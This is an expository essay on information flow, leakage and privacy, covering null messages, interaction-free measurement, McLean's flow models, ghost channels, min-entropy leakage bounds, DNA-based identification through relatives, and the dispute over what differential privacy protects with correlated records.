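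A null message also requires a clock, but the recipient uses it to tell when a deadline has passed. In another of Ben-Zvi's examples, Zoe has arranged to pick up Xerxes for a movie at 7:45. If nothing can interfere with the plan, Xerxes can look at the clock to know when she will arrive. But suppose she can come only if her meetings end by 6:50, and she has promised to phone by 7:00 if they don't. If the phone hasn't rung by 7:00, Xerxes knows that her meetings ended on time. He couldn't have learned this from the clock alone, because whether Zoe phones depends on when her meetings end.

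Ben-Zvi wants gains in knowledge to reflect information flow, so he counts only knowledge of events that nobody could have predicted from the protocol. This rule excludes the watches and includes Zoe's meetings.

A person can also use a deadline to learn what someone else knows without hearing from him, even when the original event was unpredictable. In Ben-Zvi's example, Alice has a check from Charlie, whose bank account is frozen. Charlie makes a deposit and writes to Alice, who forwards the news to Bob, the banker who can reactivate the account. Her letter is sure to arrive within five days. After five days, she knows that Bob knows about the deposit, so she can safely cash the check.

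In an asynchronous system, Chandy and Misra's theorem would require a chain of messages from Bob to Alice for her to learn what he knows. Here Bob sends nothing, and his silence isn't a null message, because he wouldn't have written to her in any case. Alice knows what Bob knows because she caused him to know it. Information about the deposit flows from Charlie to Alice and on to Bob, but none flows from Bob to Alice.

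### A bomb that doesn't explode

In the examples of silence, everyone can agree that no message traveled. In 1993 the physicists Avshalom Elitzur and Lev Vaidman proposed an experiment in which it is harder to settle whether one did. The experiment involves a collection of bombs, some live and some duds. A live bomb explodes if its trigger absorbs a single photon, a particle of light. A dud lets the photon through undisturbed. The task is to identify a live bomb without setting it off.

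The experimenter puts the bomb on one of two paths through an interferometer. A half-silvered mirror at the entrance opens both paths to a photon, and another at the exit brings them together and leads to two detectors, C and D. In quantum mechanics, each path contributes a number called an amplitude to each detector. The probability that a detector clicks is the squared magnitude of the sum of its amplitudes.

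The experimenter adjusts the paths so that their amplitudes are 1/2 and 1/2 at C but 1/2 and −1/2 at D. With a dud in place, the amplitudes at D cancel, so the photon always reaches C. A live bomb blocks one path, leaving only the other path's amplitude at each detector. That amplitude has size 1/2, so the photon reaches each detector with probability 1/4.

| Bomb | Explosion | Click at C | Click at D |
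|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Dud | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A click at D proves that the bomb is live without setting it off. If half the bombs are live, a click at C lowers the probability that this one is live from 1/2 to 1/5. An experimenter who repeats the test after every click at C will eventually identify a third of the live bombs and explode the rest. Later designs save more of the live bombs by sending the photon past the bomb many times, with only a small amplitude on the bomb's path each time. With 100 passes, about 98 percent of live bombs would survive in theory.

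Physicists call this interaction-free measurement. On a difference-making account, information clearly flows from the bomb to the detectors, because replacing a dud with a live bomb raises the probability of a click at D from 0 to 1/4. It is less clear whether anything was transmitted. The bomb would have exploded if it had absorbed the photon, which suggests that the photon took the other path. If so, it is puzzling that the state of a bomb on a path the photon didn't take could affect where the photon ended up.

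The answer depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In David Bohm's theory, the photon takes only one path, but a wave that guides it travels along both. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Vaidman favors, the photon does set off the bomb, but in another branch of the universe.

Physicists also dispute whether two people can communicate without any particle passing between them. In 2013 Hatim Salih and colleagues proposed a protocol in which Bob sends Alice a bit by either blocking his end of a channel or leaving it open. His choice determines which of Alice's detectors clicks. Salih's group argued that in the ideal case no photon passes through the channel, whichever bit Bob sends.

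Vaidman accepted that no photon is in the channel when it is blocked, a case that resembles a live bomb, but not when it is open. He argued that a photon has been wherever it leaves even a very weak trace, and that photons in this protocol leave a weak trace in the open channel. Defenders replied that any photon that entered the channel would have been lost before it reached the detectors Alice uses to read the bit. In 2019 Yakir Aharonov and Vaidman proposed a modification that removes the trace, and argued that the modified protocol does work without a photon in the channel.

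In either version, Bob's choice changes what Alice sees. To keep his choice secret, he would have to close the channel permanently, even if no photon ever passes through it.

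## Common causes and correlated secrets

In the shared-switch box, an observer can learn the secret from the lamp even though the secret has no effect on the lamp. McLean had objected that nondeducibility captures sharing and not flow, and in 1990 he tried to write a definition that detects flow using only probabilities.

### Why inference has no direction

Nondeducibility, which forbids low-level observations to rule out high-level possibilities, is symmetric because of Bayes' rule. For any high-level values H and low-level values L,

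P(H | L) · P(L) = P(L | H) · P(H).

If H and L are each possible on their own, seeing L rules out H (P(H | L) = 0) exactly when seeing H rules out L (P(L | H) = 0). Likewise, L makes H more likely exactly when H makes L more likely.

Most security policies restrict information flow in one direction. Suppose an office keeps an audit file that records everything its clerks type and that only managers can read. A clerk who has just typed "approve" can rule out an audit file that contains "reject" at that point. If the audit file counts as high-level information, the system violates nondeducibility, although information flowed only from the clerk to the file. McLean thought nondeducibility was better suited to compartmentalization, where two departments must learn nothing about each other.

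Sutherland's model avoids the problem by protecting only what high-level users enter, which can leave secrets that the system produces for them unprotected. McLean's example is a program that generates cryptographic keys from a seed that a low-level user supplies. No high-level user enters anything, so the program would count as secure even if it printed every key on a low-level screen.

### The audit file that comes first

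One way to give information a direction is to use time. McLean divides a system's history into successive states and writes Hₜ and Lₜ for all the high-level and low-level values at time t. His first model calls a system secure if high-level values never help to predict the low-level values that come next:

P(Lₜ | Hₜ₋₁, Lₜ₋₁) = P(Lₜ | Lₜ₋₁).

An ordinary audit file passes because it changes only after the clerk's entry. The condition includes Lₜ₋₁ because a low-level user can combine what she sees at different times, such as the hidden coin K at one moment and S ⊕ K at the next. The model also detects leaks that only change probabilities, and timing leaks if the low-level values include how long each operation took.

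McLean then gives an example that defeats this model. Low-level users might crash a machine before it can log what they have written. To prevent this, the machine writes every value to the high-level audit file first and to the low-level file afterward. Suppose a user enters a bit W, equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| Step | Audit file (high-level) | User's file (low-level) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: user enters W | blank | blank |
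| 1 | W | blank |
| 2 | W | W |

At step 1 the user's file is blank, so the probability that it will contain a 1 at step 2, given that file alone, is 1/2. For someone who also sees a 1 in the audit file, the probability is 1. The system therefore fails the test, even though the audit file hasn't influenced the user's file. As in the shared switch example, a common cause influenced both, but here that cause, the user's entry, reached the audit file sooner.

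Whether McLean is right about this case depends on how the machine enforces the order. If it writes to the audit file and then to the user's file without checking, altering the audit entry between the two steps would leave the user's file unchanged. If it instead reads the audit file back and continues only when the entry is correct, a manager who could alter the audit file could send the user one bit per entry by choosing whether to block the second write. As long as nobody interferes, both designs produce the same records with the same probabilities, but only the design with the check has a causal flow from high to low.

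### A longer history

McLean's next model, the Flow Model or FM, uses the whole past instead of one step:

P(Lₜ | all earlier H, all earlier L) = P(Lₜ | all earlier L).

If the user's entry at step 0 counts as a low-level value, the low-level history already contains W. The audit file then adds nothing to the prediction, and the system passes.

This solution works only if the low-level history contains the common cause. Suppose the machine tosses a coin itself, records the result in the audit file and then shows it to the user. Until the result appears, it can be predicted from the audit file but not from the low-level history. The system therefore fails FM, even though the audit file doesn't influence the user's screen. McLean wrote that FM depends on the assumption that a complete list of a system's objects and their histories is enough to separate harmless correlations from breaches, and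 he didn't claim to have solved the general problem.

FM amounts to requiring zero transfer entropy from high to low, though it was proposed ten years before Schreiber introduced that measure. It can therefore also miss causal influence that is present. For example, Ay and Polani's two bits that copy each other pass FM even though each determines the other.

McLean concluded that a model has to include the programs that connect events as well as the events themselves. He proposed treating programs as inputs. Any output that needs protection must then come from high-level data or a high-level program, so protecting the inputs is enough. The key generator becomes a high-level input, and an audit record made only from low-level data and programs is no longer a secret in itself, even if only managers can read it. This stretches the meaning of "high-level", because a program that everyone knows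 would have to count as high-level if it took so many resources to run that its results were worth protecting.

The older Bell–LaPadula model handles the audit file without probabilities. It forbids low-level programs to read high-level files and high-level programs to write to low-level ones. If "read" means that the file can influence the program, and "write" means the reverse, a low-level program may write to the audit file first but may not read it back, which is the right answer for both designs. But the model leaves "read" and "write" undefined, and McLean points out that one could interpret them to permit every flow, or none.

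### Two televisions and one broadcast

Philosophers disagree about whether a common cause is enough for information to pass between two things. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske considered two receivers of the same broadcast. *No communication without manipulation* (López and Lombardi 2018) describes them as two television sets tuned to the same station. Someone watching one set knows what is on the other, although neither set affects the other. Dretske held that information passes between the sets without a physical link, along what he called a ghost channel.

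Dretske's view follows from how he defined information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he held that a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but would be less than 1 without the signal. He also accepted what he called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A goal on one screen carries the information that the station is broadcasting a goal. For a viewer who knows that the other set is on, working and tuned to the same station, the broadcast carries the information that the other screen shows the goal too, so the first screen also carries that information.

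One thing does not carry information about another if the two match only by coincidence. Dretske notes that a thermometer carries information about the room it is in, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm. But if one thermostat kept both rooms at the same temperature, the thermometer would carry information about both.

López and Lombardi deny that the televisions are communicating. On their account, communication requires that someone could change the state of the destination by intervening at the source, and switching off one set does nothing to the other. They also point out that calling one set the source and the other the destination is arbitrary, whereas a real sender and receiver can't swap roles. This is a good objection to calling the link communication, but someone watching one set can still learn what the other is showing, even if that was meant to be secret.

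Knowledge may require some causal connection, though not necessarily a flow from the fact to the person who knows it. Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, proposed that a person knows a fact only if it is causally connected in an appropriate way with her belief in it. In the simplest case, the fact causes the belief, as when she sees a vase. But people also seem to know things about the future, which can't cause present beliefs. Suppose a man tells a friend on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and then he goes. His intention caused both the trip and, through what he said, the friend's belief. Goldman calls this common-cause structure Pattern 2 and counts the friend's belief as knowledge.

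A common cause gives someone knowledge only if it causes both the belief and the fact believed. In a variation of the example, the man changes his mind about going downtown, but on Monday kidnappers force him to go there at gunpoint. His friend's belief is still true and was just as well supported, but the friend didn't know that the man would go, because the man's intention didn't cause the trip.

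In a similar variation on the shared-switch box, someone has secretly cut the wire from the switch to the secret and set the secret to 1 by hand, and the switch happens to be in position 1 as well. The observer sees the lamp light up and becomes certain that the secret is 1. By Goldman's theory she doesn't know it, but her probabilities have changed exactly as much as if the wire were intact. If the secret is a password, she can now log in, so the person who set it has reason to care about her probabilities as well as what she knows in Goldman's sense.

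Cutting the wire can also protect the secret. If the owner changes the secret to 0 by hand, the lamp stays lit and the observer is wrong about the secret.

### Correlation as a channel

Common causes usually produce weaker correlations than the shared switch does. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) describes a system with two correlated inputs. The output depends on only one input but also has mutual information with the other.

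Researchers who measure leaks use the term "Dalenius leakage" for what an observer learns about the other input, and *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls it collateral leakage. The first term is named after the statistician Tore Dalenius. Cynthia Dwork credited him with a privacy goal and showed that it could not be met, using an example in which a statistic about strangers reveals one man's height.

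Smith (2014), in *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum*, describes it as the result of two channels in sequence. Let S be the secret, R the thing that the system actually processes and O what the observer sees. The correlation between S and R acts as a channel from S to R, and the system is a channel from R to O. Together they give

P(o | s) = Σᵣ P(r | s) · P(o | r).

The channel from S to R can be a ghost channel, in which nothing travels and the probabilities only describe how often the values of S and R occur together.

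Suppose Ann and Ben vote in a secret ballot after hearing the same advice. An outsider thinks Ann is equally likely to have voted yes or no, but knows that Ben votes the same way as Ann nine times in ten. When Ben tells the outsider that he voted yes, the outsider's chance of guessing Ann's vote correctly rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Min-entropy leakage measures this improvement as the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances:

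log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits.

The mutual information is lower, about 0.53 bits. Security researchers often prefer min-entropy leakage because an attacker may need only one correct guess. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) gives an example, taken from earlier work by Smith, of a system that reveals a whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. If the secret is a random 64-bit key, the mutual information is only 8 bits. But the chance of guessing the key rises from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to about 1 in 8, so the min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits.

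Knowing how often Ann and Ben agree doesn't by itself help the outsider guess Ann's vote. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues make this point about correlations in general in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. The outsider's chance of guessing Ann's vote correctly stays at 0.5 until Ben speaks, and what he says depends only on his own vote.

### A limit for every correlation

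Nobody can list every correlation that an attacker might know or later discover. But Alvim and colleagues prove that a system's leakage about any correlated secret can't exceed the system's own capacity. The capacity is the most that the output could leak about R itself, whatever the observer's initial probabilities for R. In bits, it equals

log₂ Σₒ maxᵣ P(o | r).

The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability that any input gives to each output. If Ben always tells the truth, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the capacity is 1 bit. The 0.85 bits about Ann's vote are within this limit, and the leakage would reach it if she and Ben always agreed. If Ben lies one time in five whichever way he voted, his answer matches Ann's vote with probability 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74. The leakage then falls to about 0.57 bits and the capacity to log₂ 1.6, or about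 0.68 bits.

For min-entropy leakage, the proof takes only a few steps:

1. After seeing o, the observer guesses the most probable secret, so her overall chance of being right is Σₒ maxₛ P(s) · P(o | s).
2. P(o | s) is an average of the values P(o | r), weighted by how likely each r is given s. An average can't exceed the largest value, so P(o | s) is at most maxᵣ P(o | r).
3. P(s) is at most maxₛ P(s), which was her chance of guessing right before she saw anything.
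4. Her new chance is therefore at most her old chance times Σₒ maxᵣ P(o | r).
5. Dividing by the old chance and taking the logarithm gives the limit.

So a truthful yes-or-no answer can at most double the chance of guessing any secret. If Ann's four-digit PIN is random, the outsider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Even if PINs turn out to be connected to votes, Ben's answer can't raise that chance above 2 in 10,000.

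This makes the theorem useful to engineers, who can calculate the limit by studying the system alone. But the theorem limits only the ratio, and the same doubling that hardly matters for a chance of 1 in 10,000 turns a chance of 1/2 into certainty. Alvim and colleagues therefore prove a similar limit for the difference between the two chances. The ratios also multiply when a system gives many answers. Fourteen truthful yes-or-no answers could make a chance up to 16,384 times larger, which is enough to reveal a four-digit PIN.

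Mestel strengthened the result by proving that the limit is exact. If every input is possible, the leakage about some correlated secret reaches the capacity or comes arbitrarily close to it, even when the system leaks nothing, by the same measure, about the input it processes.

Alvim and colleagues describe a cancer test that is positive for 90 percent of people with cancer and 7 percent of people without it, in a population where 1 person in 125 has cancer. After a positive result, the probability of cancer is only about 9 percent. The best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage about cancer is zero. However, the test's capacity is log₂(0.90 + 0.93), or about 0.87 bits.

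Now suppose a clinic has 125 patients, and an attacker knows which one of them has cancer. One patient, chosen at random, takes the test anonymously, and the secret is that patient's identity. If the result is positive, the attacker guesses the patient with cancer. If it is negative, she guesses any of the others. Her chance of being right rises from 1/125 to 1.83/125, so the test leaks the full 0.87 bits about who took it. Who takes the test affects the result, so there is also a causal flow here, but the formula is the same for a correlation without one.

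A system that reveals less about one secret can reveal more about another. In a version of an example from Smith, one of three people, two men and a woman, wrote an anonymous letter, and each is equally likely to have written it. One informant names one of the two people who didn't write it, chosen at random. Another gives a red signal with probability 2/3 if a man wrote the letter and 1/4 if the woman did, and a green signal otherwise.

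| What the observer guesses | Chance beforehand | After hearing one innocent name | After seeing the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The author's sex | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The informant who names an innocent person helps more with identifying the author, but the signal helps more with guessing the author's sex. Smith describes a condition that rules out such reversals. System A never leaks more than system B, for any goal and any initial probabilities, exactly when someone could produce A's output by processing B's output without looking at the input. The statistician David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s. The signal doesn't meet the condition, because nobody could generate it correctly from the innocent name alone.

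Bordenabe and Smith (2016) prove in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow* that considering every possible correlated secret is equivalent to considering every goal an attacker might have. They also give tighter limits for cases where the probabilities of the secret and of the input are known, even if the correlation between them isn't.

### Identification through relatives' DNA

A genetic test can reveal facts about people who never took it. Suppose a woman learns that she has a rare genetic variant, most likely inherited from one of her parents. Each of her siblings had about an even chance of inheriting it too, so the probability that her brother has it may rise from less than one percent to about 50 percent. His genes did not influence her result, and their parents' genes are the common cause. If his daughter were tested instead, his genes would influence the result, because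 she inherited some of them.

More distant relatives share less DNA, but shared DNA comes in long stretches that a computer can recognize. Third cousins, who have a pair of great-great-grandparents in common, share a little under one percent of their DNA on average. In 2018 California police used such matches to identify Joseph DeAngelo as the Golden State Killer. They uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to the genealogy website GEDmatch, found distant cousins of the killer and worked through their family trees.

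This case combines causal flow with a common cause. The DNA at the crime scene came from DeAngelo, so there was a causal flow from him to the police. But a DNA profile doesn't contain a name, and the police couldn't identify him from it alone. They identified him through his cousins' profiles, which he had not influenced.

Later in 2018, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used a database of 1.28 million people to estimate that about 60 percent of such searches for Americans of European descent would turn up a third cousin or closer relative. A database covering only 2 percent of a population would provide such a match for nearly everyone in that population. A match leaves about 850 candidates on average, but knowing the person's sex, their age to within five years and where they live to within 100 miles would reduce the list to about 17.

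Consumer databases have since grown well beyond that size. By 2025 AncestryDNA had results for more than 25 million people and 23andMe for about 15 million. Both companies refuse to let police search their databases without a legal order, and in 2019 GEDmatch began to exclude its users from searches for criminal suspects unless they opted in. Police have still used the method in hundreds of cases. The opt-in rule gives a choice to the cousin who uploaded a profile, but not to the person it helps identify. The same problem arises when people answer surveys about traits that run in their families.

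The limit on Dalenius leakage offers little protection here. Consumer tests typically read hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome, so a published profile's capacity far exceeds the roughly 33 bits needed to single out one person among eight billion.

### Deduction from what one already knows

An attacker can also guess a secret without observing anything new. Suppose half of a company's employees never change the default password, and an attacker knows this. She has a 0.5 chance of getting into any given account on her first try. That is a serious weakness, but the min-entropy leakage is zero because she has observed nothing that raised her chance.

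A deduction can look like a leak when someone makes it just after an announcement. If the outsider had already heard from someone else how Ben voted, her chance of guessing Ann's vote was 0.9 before he spoke, and his announcement added nothing. Dretske allows for this by including what the receiver already knows in his definition of information. In his chess example, a player learns from a signal that an opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that only one other square is possible, the signal also carries the information that the knight is there. For someone who doesn't know this, it carries only the information that the knight is not on the first square.

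The order in which an observer learns things therefore determines which observation leaks the secret. Suppose the outsider hears Ben's vote and learns a week later how often he and Ann agree. Her probability for Ann's vote stays at 0.5 when she hears Ben's vote, then rises to 0.9 when she learns about the correlation. Alvim and colleagues give a medical example. Knowing a person's favorite dish may be harmless today, but researchers might later find that people who like it are prone to a certain disease. The leak would then come from the study, even if the person took no part in it, and withdrawing the study wouldn't help once people had read it.

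Sometimes a person infers a fact without observing anything new. In another of Goldman's examples, a man remembers having a fire in his fireplace last night and infers that smoke came out of his chimney. The fire caused both the smoke and his memory, so this is also Pattern 2. Suppose he first makes the inference at breakfast, having observed nothing new since the night before. By the possible-worlds definition, he learned about the smoke when he saw the fire, provided he already knew that his fires always send smoke up the chimney. In everyday terms, he worked it out at breakfast, but no restriction on what he could observe then could have prevented the inference.

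## The dispute over what differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is the best-known attempt to protect the people in a database when statistics about them are published. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. No method can stop an observer from combining a published statistic with what she already knows, and a statistic from which nobody could learn anything would be useless. Since 2011 researchers have argued about whether this limit is enough to protect people whose records are correlated with other people's, such as relatives in a genetic survey.

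### A limit on the effect of one record

Let x be a database with one record per person, and let A be an algorithm that uses some randomness to compute a result from it. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every result o and any two databases x and x′ that differ in only one record,

P(A(x) = o) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) = o).

The probabilities here come only from the algorithm's random choices. A record can be blank, so the limit also covers a person's decision not to take part. If ε = 0.1, then e^ε ≈ 1.105, so changing or withholding a record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

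The statistician S. L. Warner introduced a simple method of this kind, randomized response, in 1965. Macdrifter's *What is Differential Privacy Link* (2016) gives a version with two coins. Someone asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. If it lands tails, she tells the truth. If it lands heads, she tosses another coin and answers yes or no depending on how it lands. She therefore says yes with probability 3/4 if the truth is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

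An observer who thought yes and no equally likely will be 75 percent sure of the truth after hearing her answer. Someone who surveys a large group can still estimate p, the share whose true answer is yes, because yes answers will make up about 1/4 + p/2 of the total. If 40 percent say yes, p is about 30 percent. The method is a one-time pad with a biased key, which changes the answer one time in four. A fair key would change it half the time, so ε would be zero and the survey could not be used to estimate p.

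An organization that people trust with their true records can publish more accurate results. For counts, Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) adds random noise from a distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, and shifting this distribution by 1 changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, so with ε = 0.1 a published count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters in a survey of 10,000 people.

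The definition limits the ratio of probabilities because a limit on their difference would allow some algorithms that clearly violate privacy. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of an algorithm that picks a person at random and publishes her whole record. In a database of 1,000 people, changing one record alters the probability of any result by at most 0.001, and the mutual information between that record and the result is also small. But the ratio is infinite, because a result that names Ada and gives her true diagnosis would have zero probability if her record contained a different one.

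### Terry Gross's height

Dwork arrived at differential privacy after proving that a more ambitious goal was impossible. Suppose that the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, is a secret, and an attacker has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells him fairly little until he learns the average heights of women of different nationalities from a published database. He then knows her height, whether or not she is in the database.

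In the example, the average works like the key to a one-time pad, and the rumor works like her height encrypted with that key. If she is not in the database, her height influences the rumor but not the average.

Dwork and Moni Naor's general proof creates such a rumor on purpose:

1. A useful database gives answers that its users couldn't have predicted.
2. Someone who knows the data turns those answers into a string of nearly random bits, r.
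3. He picks a secret y about some person and announces y ⊕ r, along with instructions for computing r from the answers.
4. The announcement is practically worthless without access to the database. Anyone who does have access can compute r and recover y.

Encryption avoids this problem because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A public database has no such key, so an attacker learns whatever an honest user learns.

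Dwork presented the result as a refutation of Dalenius, who she said wanted a database to reveal nothing about an individual that people couldn't learn without it. Smith calls her account "completely unfair to Dalenius". In 1977 Dalenius did define a disclosure as any case where a published statistic lets someone determine a person's data more accurately, but he never asked for disclosure to be eliminated. He wrote that "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics", and proposed weighing the amount of disclosure against the benefit of the statistics. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024), in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, read him the same way. Dwork's theorem is still valuable because it proves something that Dalenius had only argued.

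Her alternative was a relative guarantee. Something bad may still come out about a person, she wrote, but "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

### Correlated records

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala began the dispute in 2011, according to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019). They thought a privacy definition should require hiding all evidence that a person took part in the process that produced the data. Suppose Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends on the site. Deleting Bob's profile and all his links leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which wouldn't exist without him. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that a person's record contains all the evidence of their participation only if the records are independent.

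In an extreme case, a differentially private count can reveal whether each person has a disease. Suppose that either everyone in a village of 100 people has caught a disease or nobody has, and a clinic publishes the number of cases with ε = 0.1. The noise added to the count has an average size of 10, which is too small to hide the difference between 0 and 100. An observer who guesses 0 or 100, whichever is closer to the published number, will be right about 99.7 percent of the time, and will then know whether any given villager is infected.

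Bailie and colleagues explain that a result computed from n completely dependent records can multiply an observer's probability for one person's data by as much as e^(nε). For the village, that limit is e^10, or about 22,000. The limit is still e^ε for an observer who already knows everyone else's records. Bailie and colleagues conclude that differential privacy protects only information unique to the individual, which nobody could work out from the other records or from knowledge of the population.

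Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal wrote in the blog post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records. They had inferred people's locations from differentially private results about Gowalla, a location-sharing network, by using the friendships between its users. Their alternative, dependent differential privacy, adds more noise when records depend more strongly on each other.

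Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in the comments. He wrote that the guarantee assumes nothing about the records and holds just as well when they are correlated. Liu and colleagues wanted a different and stronger guarantee. Differential privacy conceals the data that comes *from* each person, but not all the data *about* her. If a study finds that smoking is bad for most people, it reveals something about every smoker, including those who took no part. McSherry doubted that this counts as a violation of privacy.

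Mittal replied that removing his own genetic data from a database might not protect him if a close relative's data stayed in it. He worried that engineers were applying differential privacy without checking whether correlations could reveal the secrets it was meant to protect, and that users might therefore not get the privacy they expected. McSherry agreed about the relative, but asked whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's data to keep his own genes secret.

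Another exchange in the same comments suggests that Liu and colleagues were partly measuring what the attacker already knew. McSherry asked why the leakage they measured should be zero when ε is zero. Changchang Liu answered that it is zero for an ordinary attacker, but not for one who knows how the records depend on each other, because that dependence would leak some information. But if ε is zero, the result has the same probabilities for every possible database, so nobody can learn anything from it, and any remaining leakage must come from the attacker's prior knowledge.

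### Ada and Byron

Tschantz and colleagues trace the disagreement to the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it. In their example, Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes influence Byron's genes, and each person's genes determine that person's record. The survey publishes a differentially private count of the positive records.

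Let D₁ be Ada's record, D₂ Byron's and O the published result. One could take "changing Ada's record has little effect on the result" to mean either of these, for every pair of values d and d′:

P(O = o | D₁ = d) ≤ e^ε · P(O = o | D₁ = d′) (associative)

P(O = o | do(D₁ = d)) ≤ e^ε · P(O = o | do(D₁ = d′)) (causal)

If the two of them are the only participants, the probabilities in these conditions are

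P(O = o | D₁ = d) = Σ_b P(D₂ = b | D₁ = d) · P(A(d, b) = o)

P(O = o | do(D₁ = d)) = Σ_b P(D₂ = b) · P(A(d, b) = o).

Setting Ada's record doesn't change the probabilities for Byron's. Differential privacy limits the change in each P(A(d, b) = o) to a factor of e^ε, so their sum, weighted by those probabilities, can't change by more than that either. Seeing Ada's record can change the probabilities for Byron's, and then the limit can fail. Differential privacy therefore implies the causal condition without any assumption about how the records are related, but it implies the associative condition only if we also assume that the records are independent or that the observer already knows all the others.

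Tschantz and colleagues also prove the converse, that an algorithm meeting the causal condition for every person and every possible population is differentially private with the same ε. Checking only the actual population wouldn't be enough. Suppose the survey published D₁ ⊕ D₂, and Byron's record were a fair coin toss unrelated to Ada's. Setting her record would then have no effect on the result's probabilities, as with the hidden coin. But in a population where Byron's record is always 0, the result would be Ada's record. This survey is not differentially private, because the definition averages only over the algorithm's randomness and never over other people's data. With ε = 0, differential privacy is the same as noninterference.

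Suppose that ε = 0.1 and that Byron always has the same status as his mother. The table shows how much the probability of a published result can differ between a positive and a negative status.

| Comparison | Records that differ | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Set Ada's record | hers | e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 |
| Set Byron's record | his | e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 |
| Set Byron's genes | his | e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 |
| Set Ada's genes | both | e^0.2 ≈ 1.221 |
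| See either one's genes or record | both | e^0.2 ≈ 1.221 |

If Ada writes down a false status, only her own record changes. If a scientist could alter her genes before Byron was born, both records would change, so the effect, measured in ε, could be twice as large. Altering Byron's genes would not change his mother's. But an observer learns equally much about both of them, because each one's status is equally good evidence about the other's. If the observer starts out 50 percent confident of Ada's status, the survey can move that to about 55 percent, compared with 52.5 percent if only one record depended on her status.

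Real inheritance is less reliable. If Byron has a 50% chance of inheriting a variant that Ada carries, and otherwise wouldn't have it, the factor for setting Ada's genes is the average of e^0.1 and e^0.2, or about 1.16.

Everyone in the dispute accepts this arithmetic. Dwork pointed out in 2006 that the limit for a group of c people is e^(cε), and that protection must weaken as groups grow. How to add up the harm to a family is less obvious. Setting Ada's and Byron's genes at once changes two records, for a joint effect of 2ε. Tschantz and colleagues prefer to add Ada's 2ε to Byron's ε, for a total of 3ε, because each of them loses some privacy.

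The example also makes McSherry's distinction more exact. A secret from Ada is her record, which she can withhold or falsify, and differential privacy limits its effect to ε whatever the family connections. Her genes are a secret about her. She can't change them, and they also affect Byron's record. Bob's introduction of Alice to Charlie resembles Ada's genes, because his joining the network affects a link that isn't part of his record. In his case the critics are complaining about real causal flow, and Tschantz and colleagues suggest modeling it directly instead of using correlations as a substitute.

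### Beliefs with and without one person's data

The causal condition concerns only the results that a survey publishes, but Kasiviswanathan and Smith give a version in terms of what an observer believes. (This is Adam Smith, another inventor of differential privacy, not the Smith who defended Dalenius.) They compare what an observer believes after seeing a result with what she would have believed after seeing the same result if the algorithm had replaced one person's record with a default value.

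Differential privacy doesn't compare an observer's beliefs before and after seeing a study's result, because no useful study could keep that change small for every observer. Suppose an insurer knows that Alice smokes, but learns of the link between smoking and lung disease only from a study. The insurer will raise her premium whether or not she took part.

Differential privacy does limit the difference that Alice's own record makes. Whatever an observer believed beforehand, the probabilities it would assign to a claim about her with and without her record differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If ε = 0.1 and the insurer estimates that Alice has a 15 percent chance of lung disease, it would have estimated between about 12 and 18 percent without her record. The exponent has a 2 because the probability of the result appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, and each can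 change by a factor of up to e^ε.

This guarantee about the observer's knowledge doesn't assume independence, but it covers only knowledge that depends on one record. Byron's record is in the survey in both of the cases that the observer compares for Ada, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the observer learns about Ada from Byron's record.

### Participants and data holders

A person deciding whether to join a survey mainly needs to know what difference joining will make, and McSherry's side answers that question better. If Byron takes part, the survey can shift the odds on Ada's status by a factor of up to 1.105 if she stays out and up to 1.221 if she joins. In the village of 100, staying out would do almost nothing to protect a villager. Tschantz and colleagues note that someone who objects to what a differentially private study might reveal would have to persuade other people not to participate.

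An organization deciding whether to publish has a different problem, because it controls everyone's records at once. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that a data holder should consider how much a release would change an attacker's beliefs. For the village clinic this change is enormous, and an infected villager would not be reassured to learn that her own record contributed little to it. The critics are right that ε alone doesn't measure how much the clinic's release would reveal.

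Recent papers still mix up the two questions. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) states that the guarantee may no longer be accurate in most practical scenarios, because most real data is correlated. Correlation can break the associative condition, but it doesn't affect whether a mechanism satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

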